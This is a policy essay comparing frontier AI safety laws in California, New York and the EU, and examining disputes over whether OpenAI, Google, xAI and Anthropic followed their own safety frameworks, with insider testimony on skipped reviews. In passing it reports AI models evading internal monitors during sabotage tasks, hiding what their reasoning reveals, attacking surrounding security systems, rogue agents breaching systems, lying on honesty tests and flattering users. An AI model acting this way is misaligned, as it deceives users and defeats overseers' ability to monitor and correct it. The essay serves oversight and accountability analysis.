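The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version specifies which topics a framework must cover, but not how safe a model must be.

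New York is stricter in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, will run the system and can write further rules.

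Neither state requires an outside audit. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it doesn't have to involve any. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. An incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

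### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and independent experts drafted the code with input from developers and more than 1,000 other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

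Companies that sign still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the code limits how they decide. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why their limits keep the risk acceptable. They must add a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. They must also estimate when they expect a model to go beyond the highest tier reached so far. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

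The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the full framework within five business days of its approval. It normally also gets a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, so an expert could notice that a virology test asked only textbook questions. At least once a year, companies must also assess whether they followed their own framework, and they must record any failures. The code explicitly covers cyberattacks, and a company has five days to report a serious one involving its model.

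The code's rules on internal governance come closer to the judicial deference that Edelman described. The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if a board committee oversees the risks, suitable executives are responsible for managing them, a separate executive monitors the process, and the company has arranged internal assurance. The monitoring executive may not also run research or product development, which is a real restriction. But the presumption depends on who holds which job, so the imaginary company's safety committee could satisfy its part of the test while still being briefed three days before launch. Separate rules on resources and risk culture might reveal the problem. For example, the code suggests checking whether employees use internal reporting channels and whether managers act on the reports.

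Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. It still matters a lot in practice, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | AI Office |
| Breaking the company's own framework | A violation in itself | A violation in itself | Evidence that the company may have breached the AI Act |
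| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to remove a model from the market | Not under this act | Not under this act | Yes |
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for new models |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be about $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

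### Enforcement up to December 2026

Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have announced a penalty against a developer under these rules. European regulators have had little time to do so, because the obligations began in August 2025 but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in August 2027.

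California has had eleven months to enforce its law and has brought no public cases. This could mean that companies are complying, that investigations are still confidential, or that nobody outside the companies knows enough to bring a case. Critics alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 broke the law, but they cannot sue over it themselves. From January 2027, two state offices must produce yearly summaries of safety incidents and employee reports, which should provide the first official figures.

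The European powers are much stronger on paper. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model for testing, and can order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The same article describes how OpenAI answered questions from two members of Congress about the Hugging Face breach without giving them the logs, but a request from the AI Office would be harder to refuse.

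Insiders can help regulators learn of violations. The AI Office has opened a confidential tool that people who work with developers can use to report them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California protects safety staff who report violations of its act, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

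### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls were working, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

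The promise of an auditor goes beyond the two state laws, and could also go beyond Anthropic's yearly check of its procedures. To say whether the controls work, an auditor will need to judge whether the tests measure the right dangers, and there is no agreed standard for that. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will also have a reason to check only whether the company followed its procedures, which is easier.

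Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Competitors can't see a rival's test results or board papers, though they have a motive to expose its failures. The committees may not add much either, judging by the risk committees that US law required banks to have.

The voluntary accord carries no legal penalty of its own, but a company that falsely announced a clean audit might break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

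### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one safety document for legal compliance and another that they adopted voluntarily. Campaign groups argue that the compliance versions are weaker.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, calls OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework* and lists what it omits. The most important omission is a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, a step that could be very expensive.

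The two documents differ less on outside testing than the campaigners suggest. Under the legal document, OpenAI "may solicit" outside views, while the *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to outside testing only when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The campaigners also object that the legal document does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging capability thresholds and safeguards. Omitting that role would remove a useful internal check, although OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group even under the *Preparedness Framework*.

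Finally, the campaigners point out that the *Preparedness Framework* applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the legal document is mostly about models released to others. Internal use is one of California's ten topics, so a framework with too little about it could itself violate the act.

OpenAI presents the legal document as an application of the *Preparedness Framework*. This is a reasonable way to organize compliance with two sets of laws, but it also lets OpenAI's lawyers choose which promises carry a penalty if broken.

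Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, drawing on the work of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. Shortly before California's act took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* instead of submitting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is much more concrete about process, including who approves releases and when outsiders review a Risk Report. Anthropic said it would keep the policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

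Keeping voluntary promises separate from the legal document may have some benefit for safety. If every missed deadline could cost $1 million, a company might stop promising anything ambitious, and it might not publish a log of its failures like the one Anthropic published in 2024. A voluntary document can also affect expensive decisions. OpenAI was applying the *Preparedness Framework* when it paused training in August 2026. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes too burdensome, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Putting that commitment in the legal document would not have prevented this, because California lets companies amend their frameworks. It would only have required Anthropic to publish its reasons, which it did anyway.

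Splitting the documents may also protect companies less than it seems. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which could also describe the voluntary documents. The ban on misleading statements covers any claim about how a company manages such risk, in any document. A court could therefore hold a company to more than its compliance document, but this reading of the act is untested.

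### New York City's hiring law

An older New York City law shows what can happen when a company has a say in whether and how a rule applies to it. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law does not require a tool to pass, so an employer may publish poor results and keep using the tool.

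For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called the absence of a posting "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these explains it.

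The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because job applicants rarely know how an employer screened them. When the comptroller's office placed test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent did not reach the right department. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

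AI developers will find it harder to avoid publishing anything, because the state laws cover only a few large companies and everyone would notice if one had no framework. Developers can still decide what the framework promises and whether a given test satisfies it. The comptroller's review is also a warning about the second decision, because two sets of officials examined the same companies and reached very different conclusions. California's attorney general will find compliance even harder to judge, since most of the evidence is inside the companies.

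### The case for letting companies write the rules

The main defense of these laws is that AI changes too quickly for detailed legislation. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that new capabilities appear faster than agencies can make rules. The organization has a stake in this argument because it runs industry self-regulation programs, but the history of safety testing supports the argument. A law passed in 2023 might have required a multiple-choice virology exam, and three years later companies could still be passing it even though it revealed little about what their models could do. Developers know their models best and can replace a bad test in a week.

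Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, has argued that California's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength for this reason. Wijen's work on strict sustainability standards suggests the same. When a company-written rule has legal force, prosecutors can at least enforce it and employees can cite it. Because its text is public, outsiders can also compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards.

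A rigid rule can distort the tests as well. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its binding commitments created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But a heavy fine or an automatic halt would increase that pressure at any company, and regulators would have trouble detecting its effects.

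California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch". The realistic alternative to a company-written standard may have been no law.

These arguments justify leaving the technical details to people who can update them quickly, but they are a weaker reason for letting each company set its own minimum. Companies do not always update their rules in time either. OpenAI had planned to revise the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not finished the revision when it announced that Astra had reached that level.

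Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. Such a board could revise a test every few months without waiting for a legislature, and no company would write the rules for its own audit. But the board would still need experts, many of whom work for the companies or hope to, and it could choose a bad test for the whole industry. New York's new office could try a modest version by requiring companies to disclose more about their tests, but its rulemaking power is meant for carrying out the act, which lets developers set the thresholds.

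## What happened when safety frameworks conflicted with releases

Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of releasing models without taking steps their own safety frameworks required. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, and OpenAI paused part of its training that summer. Many of the accusations come from The Midas Project, a campaign group, so it helps to compare them with the frameworks' wording and the companies' replies.

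### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but applied the classification as a precaution.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before outside customers get it. It also needs safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", in case the model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.

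OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company also called its wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

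The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, also treats High cyber capability as enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. In OpenAI's favor, these safeguards address the risk that a model could get around sandboxing or monitoring, and the framework describes that risk only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

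The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have avoided this argument by accepting that the safeguards were required and arguing that the model's limited autonomy met the requirement. It would then have had to set out the evidence and its weaknesses in a safeguards report. Instead, it used the same claim to argue that the requirement did not apply.

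The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones, although it said its Safety Advisory Group agreed with the conclusion. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI described the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". However, *Model Evaluation*, by the outside security lab Irregular, reports that the model finished none of the lab's multi-stage scenarios and failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors and noted that this could weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

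OpenAI's claim about the model is therefore easier to defend than its reading of the clause. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so no authority has publicly settled the question. OpenAI could have settled it for future models by rewriting the clause, but it had not updated the framework by September, according to Not For Private Gain. The Hugging Face breach in July was the kind of danger the clause describes. The breach doesn't show that OpenAI misread the clause in February, but given that danger, seven months was a long time to leave the clause ambiguous.

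### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to conduct evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

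The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said it had also run more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of the new model. If so, customers may have used a new model for a week while Google cited evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

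The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it looks. A mode that reasons for longer should do better on hard puzzles even with the same underlying model, so a fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. A puzzle score also reveals little about the dangers Google tests for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists these as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. But the clause Gallagher quotes covers any material increase in performance, and an increase of more than 50 percentage points would be hard to call immaterial.

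Google may well have met its obligation. If it tested the updated Deep Think before February 12, the remaining complaint is that it did not publish the results. If it tested the model after the launch, or tested only the older one, it probably broke its rule. Google could settle the question by publishing the date of each evaluation and which model version it tested.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a full version of its framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher writes that under this version xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent.

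xAI's defense was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This has some logic, because people use a coding model to write software and not to learn facts about the world. However, a coding model often works through long tasks by itself and reports on its progress. If it lies about whether its code passed a test, the person supervising it may not notice that anything is wrong. Gallagher argues for this reason that dishonesty may be more dangerous in such a model. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier.

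If Gallagher describes the rule correctly, this is the clearest case of policy-practice decoupling among the AI companies. xAI had run the test and knew the score, so lack of capacity doesn't explain it. Lack of time doesn't explain it either, because holding back the model would have required no new staff or tools.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained the model until it just passed the test. A single score can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the model on new questions of the same kind could. Still, the numerical limit had one advantage over OpenAI's clause on misalignment, which was that anyone could compare 71.9 with 50.

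### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have particular safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

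Holden Karnofsky gave a different reason: binding commitments created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Suppose a policy requires a pause if a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the test results are ambiguous. A pause could set the company back months while its rivals continue, and the employees interpreting the results know this. The more a pause would hurt the company, the more reason they have to conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold. Without an automatic pause, they might find it easier to say that the model could be dangerous and explain what the company will do about it.

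Karnofsky is describing a risk, not a known failure at Anthropic, but some of the evidence from other companies fits his argument. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so under its reading of the framework it did not have to provide more safeguards. Neither this conclusion nor Grok's score of 49 percent shows that commercial pressure affected anyone's judgment, though such pressure would produce results like these.

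OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026, by contrast, shows that a severe consequence does not always stop a company from announcing a dangerous capability. The company declared that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, even though its framework required a halt in development at that level. However, OpenAI could end the halt itself by specifying adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's argument should apply most strongly where a company does not know how to make a model safe, because a pause could then last indefinitely.

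Even if he is right about the pressure, that doesn't mean Anthropic had to drop the pause. The pressure exists because the company that judges the model also bears the cost of an unfavorable judgment. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Those evaluators might make mistakes, but they would not lose revenue by reporting a dangerous capability. Dropping the pause may also just move the pressure to the chief executive and the responsible officer, who judge the Risk Reports and also know what a delay would cost.

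The change also has a simpler explanation. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that policies of this kind "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Their prediction and Karnofsky's argument both fit what Anthropic did in February, but they imply different behavior afterward. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to report dangerous capabilities and should sometimes accept delays because of them.

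Anthropic slowed down at least once after it dropped the commitment, as Nolan (2026) reported on September 2 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. This shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But it is not a good test of Karnofsky's argument, because security incidents prompted the pause and OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier. A better test would be a delay after an ambiguous test result, with no public incident and no rival doing the same.

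### Astra and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined the Critical level of capability but not the safeguards a Critical model would need. The company had to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI set out stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra agents, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Work that already met the controls could continue.

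On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, it rated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had not finished its planned revision of the framework, so the framework did not define safeguards for the Critical level.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that it specified safeguards in separate announcements, and that detailed rules written in 2025 might not have suited a 2026 model. It had also strengthened its controls before it restarted the large run. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures instead of drawing them from existing standards. Because OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it in the same few weeks, with a launch pending, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed a demanding test or OpenAI chose requirements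 that Astra could meet.

A standard could have settled in advance how to treat results like those from OpenAI's monitoring tests. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its reasoning revealed. When researchers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

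Other results were encouraging. In one evaluation, researchers gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported on September 1 that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company revised the system card to explain how this evaluation related to Astra's training. It also added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

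OpenAI weighed the good results against the bad ones and decided to release the model. That may have been the right decision. But if the framework had stated beforehand how often the monitors must catch a model attempting sabotage, readers could have checked whether Astra met the requirement.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December, although its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from research to deployment.

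### What slowed OpenAI in August

The pause in August is the best public example of a developer making a large sacrifice for safety. Besides stopping some of its training, OpenAI moved work into more secure environments, which caused "great cost and delays" to its research, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under its new monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

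It is less clear how much of this the *Preparedness Framework* caused. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. In its September account, it linked the two-week pause specifically to the breach. The finding about Astra had narrower effects that are easier to trace. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet the new controls and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, where previously it had monitored only training and evaluations.

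The framework did not prompt a similar response to earlier signs of trouble. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the breach but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The August pause shows that OpenAI will delay valuable work for safety, but mainly after a publicly known accident. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework itself has an effect, because OpenAI imposed them in response to test results and Astra had no part in the breach.

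### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

When a company repeals a rule before doing what the rule prohibited, its practice still matches its policy. Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause and explained why, whereas xAI kept its limit and released a model that exceeded it. Open revision is more honest and lets customers, employees and legislators object, but the effect on a particular launch can be the same. If a company loosens its framework whenever it would delay a model, the framework is governance theater even if staff follow every version exactly.

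OpenAI's 2025 revision shows why a single change is hard to judge. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The revision allowed it to release a model rated High with sufficient safeguards. In June 2025, two months after the change, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. The old rule would have blocked them only if OpenAI had rated their risk above "medium" with safeguards in place. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, but made AI self-improvement a separate category with its own thresholds.

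OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms that the rival has released a critical-risk model without comparable protection, and if lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Fortune suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Writing an exception in advance is better than inventing one at a launch, because outsiders can check whether the company followed it. OpenAI did not rely on this exception when it explained the release of Astra.

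Revising a rule after a model tests badly is a stronger sign that a company is avoiding the rule than revising it before the model is tested. OpenAI explained its narrow reading of the misalignment clause in the report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, when it already knew that the reading would exempt the model from a requirement. Companies could reduce suspicion by applying the old rule to any model already in training and the new rule only to later ones.

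People should also be able to test the reasons a company gives. If Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because rivals would not stop, it could say what agreement among them would lead it to restore the commitment. If it dropped the commitment to get more honest assessments, an outside expert could compare how a sample of assessments from before and after the change treated ambiguous results, without knowing which were which. It would also help to know whether the new policy ever delays a model. Anthropic's pause in September is some evidence, but it is weak because it was a single event soon after a security incident.

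### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual disputes can give a misleading picture, because campaigners look for violations and companies publicize their successes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, takes a more systematic approach. It examines the eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple signed in July 2024.

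The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on wording from the pledges. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the question described.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83 percent |
| Average of 16 companies | 54 percent |
| Apple (lowest) | 13 percent |
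| Average for protecting model weights | 17 percent |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had the highest overall scores, with at least 60 percent each.

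A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, and Apple had only five months to act before the cutoff.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This treated the companies consistently, but it also let a company score well by documenting its work thoroughly, even if that work affected no release. OpenAI's high score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra. As with the employers' grievance procedures that Edelman studied, counting structures is much easier than finding out what they do.

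Research on the newer safety frameworks has a similar gap. METR's comparison of 12 companies examined the content of their policies, not whether staff followed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher, it also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited.

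Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what evidence would show that a company has met them. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to fulfill it and whether they would have done the same without it.

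## Insider accounts of safety reviews skipped, rushed or overruled

Outsiders can compare a company's safety framework with what it released, but they seldom learn who asked for more time or who refused. Employees know more about these decisions, and in 2026 several described them publicly, some under oath.

The sworn accounts come from *Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. Two former insiders testified about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that assessed new models before release.

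### An exemption the lawyer did not confirm

On May 6, jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

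Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and found that his account did not match Altman's. *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she then made sure the model went through the board anyway. By her account, the company nearly skipped a review.

The review could have been skipped without anyone overruling the board if people had believed that the rule did not apply, just as the imaginary company's product team could avoid a review by calling its model a minor update. The review went ahead because a senior executive checked with the lawyer. A junior employee who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have accepted it. A company could rely less on individuals checking such claims by requiring its lawyers to send every exemption to the board in writing.

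Murati's testimony does not establish that Altman lied. She knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but Altman may have misunderstood the legal department. Messages from the time would be better evidence than her memory of the conversations. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Altman with former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty, Altman rejected Molo's description of them. He also testified that he had not been trying to deceive OpenAI's directors, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

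Murati has a possible motive for criticizing Altman, because she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she supported his return after the directors fired him in November 2023. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she did so because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Her support for his return makes simple hostility a less likely explanation for her testimony.

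Some of what jurors heard about reviews was hypothetical. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer is not evidence that Altman did this. If Molo meant the model Murati described, his assumption also contradicts her testimony that the board reviewed it.

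### Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India

The day after the jury saw Murati's deposition, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she conceded that the model did not present a huge risk but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

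The New York Times first reported the episode in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft initially denied that its tests in India had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4. The episode caused no known harm, but Microsoft's admission makes it the better documented of the two.

Campbell's concession does not excuse the lapse. A company usually learns that a model is fairly harmless by reviewing it, so people who skip the review for harmless models are guessing its result. But a full review of every small trial would waste time that reviewers could spend on more dangerous models. A reasonable compromise would be a short review, after which the reviewers could order a longer one.

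The case also shows that an internal review may not bind a business partner. Microsoft already had the model and could give users access to it while OpenAI's reviewers were still waiting to see it. OpenAI could have prevented this by withholding the model until the board had decided, but that would have slowed the two companies' joint work.

### What the verdict decided

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, without deciding whether Murati's or Campbell's account was true. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

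The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati. A decision on the substance of the case might not have settled it either, because a jury could have ruled on Musk's claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment without determining which models the deployment safety board had reviewed.

The trial still produced better evidence than most press interviews. Witnesses risked prosecution for lying, and OpenAI's lawyers could ask Campbell questions that a sympathetic interviewer might have left out. But each side asked only what it thought would help its case, so the testimony covers a few striking episodes and includes little about how the board handled an ordinary launch.

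### Rushed tests and missing computing power in 2024

The Washington Post reported in July 2024, relying mostly on anonymous employees, that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's testing for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. It also reported that staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

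OpenAI ran the tests, so the dispute is about whether a week was long enough. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-4o's release doesn't settle this, because a harmless model would usually cause none even if its testing was rushed. The invitations are more informative, since they suggest that the company did not expect the tests to change the launch date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to evaluate new OpenAI models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient. Better automation could explain part of the change, but automation saves less time when human experts have to try out a model.

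OpenAI has publicly described overruling one warning. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company launched anyway because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and said that such concerns could block future launches even if the numbers were favorable. OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake, so this account is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. If OpenAI published its testers' objections, outsiders could check whether it follows the new rule at later launches.

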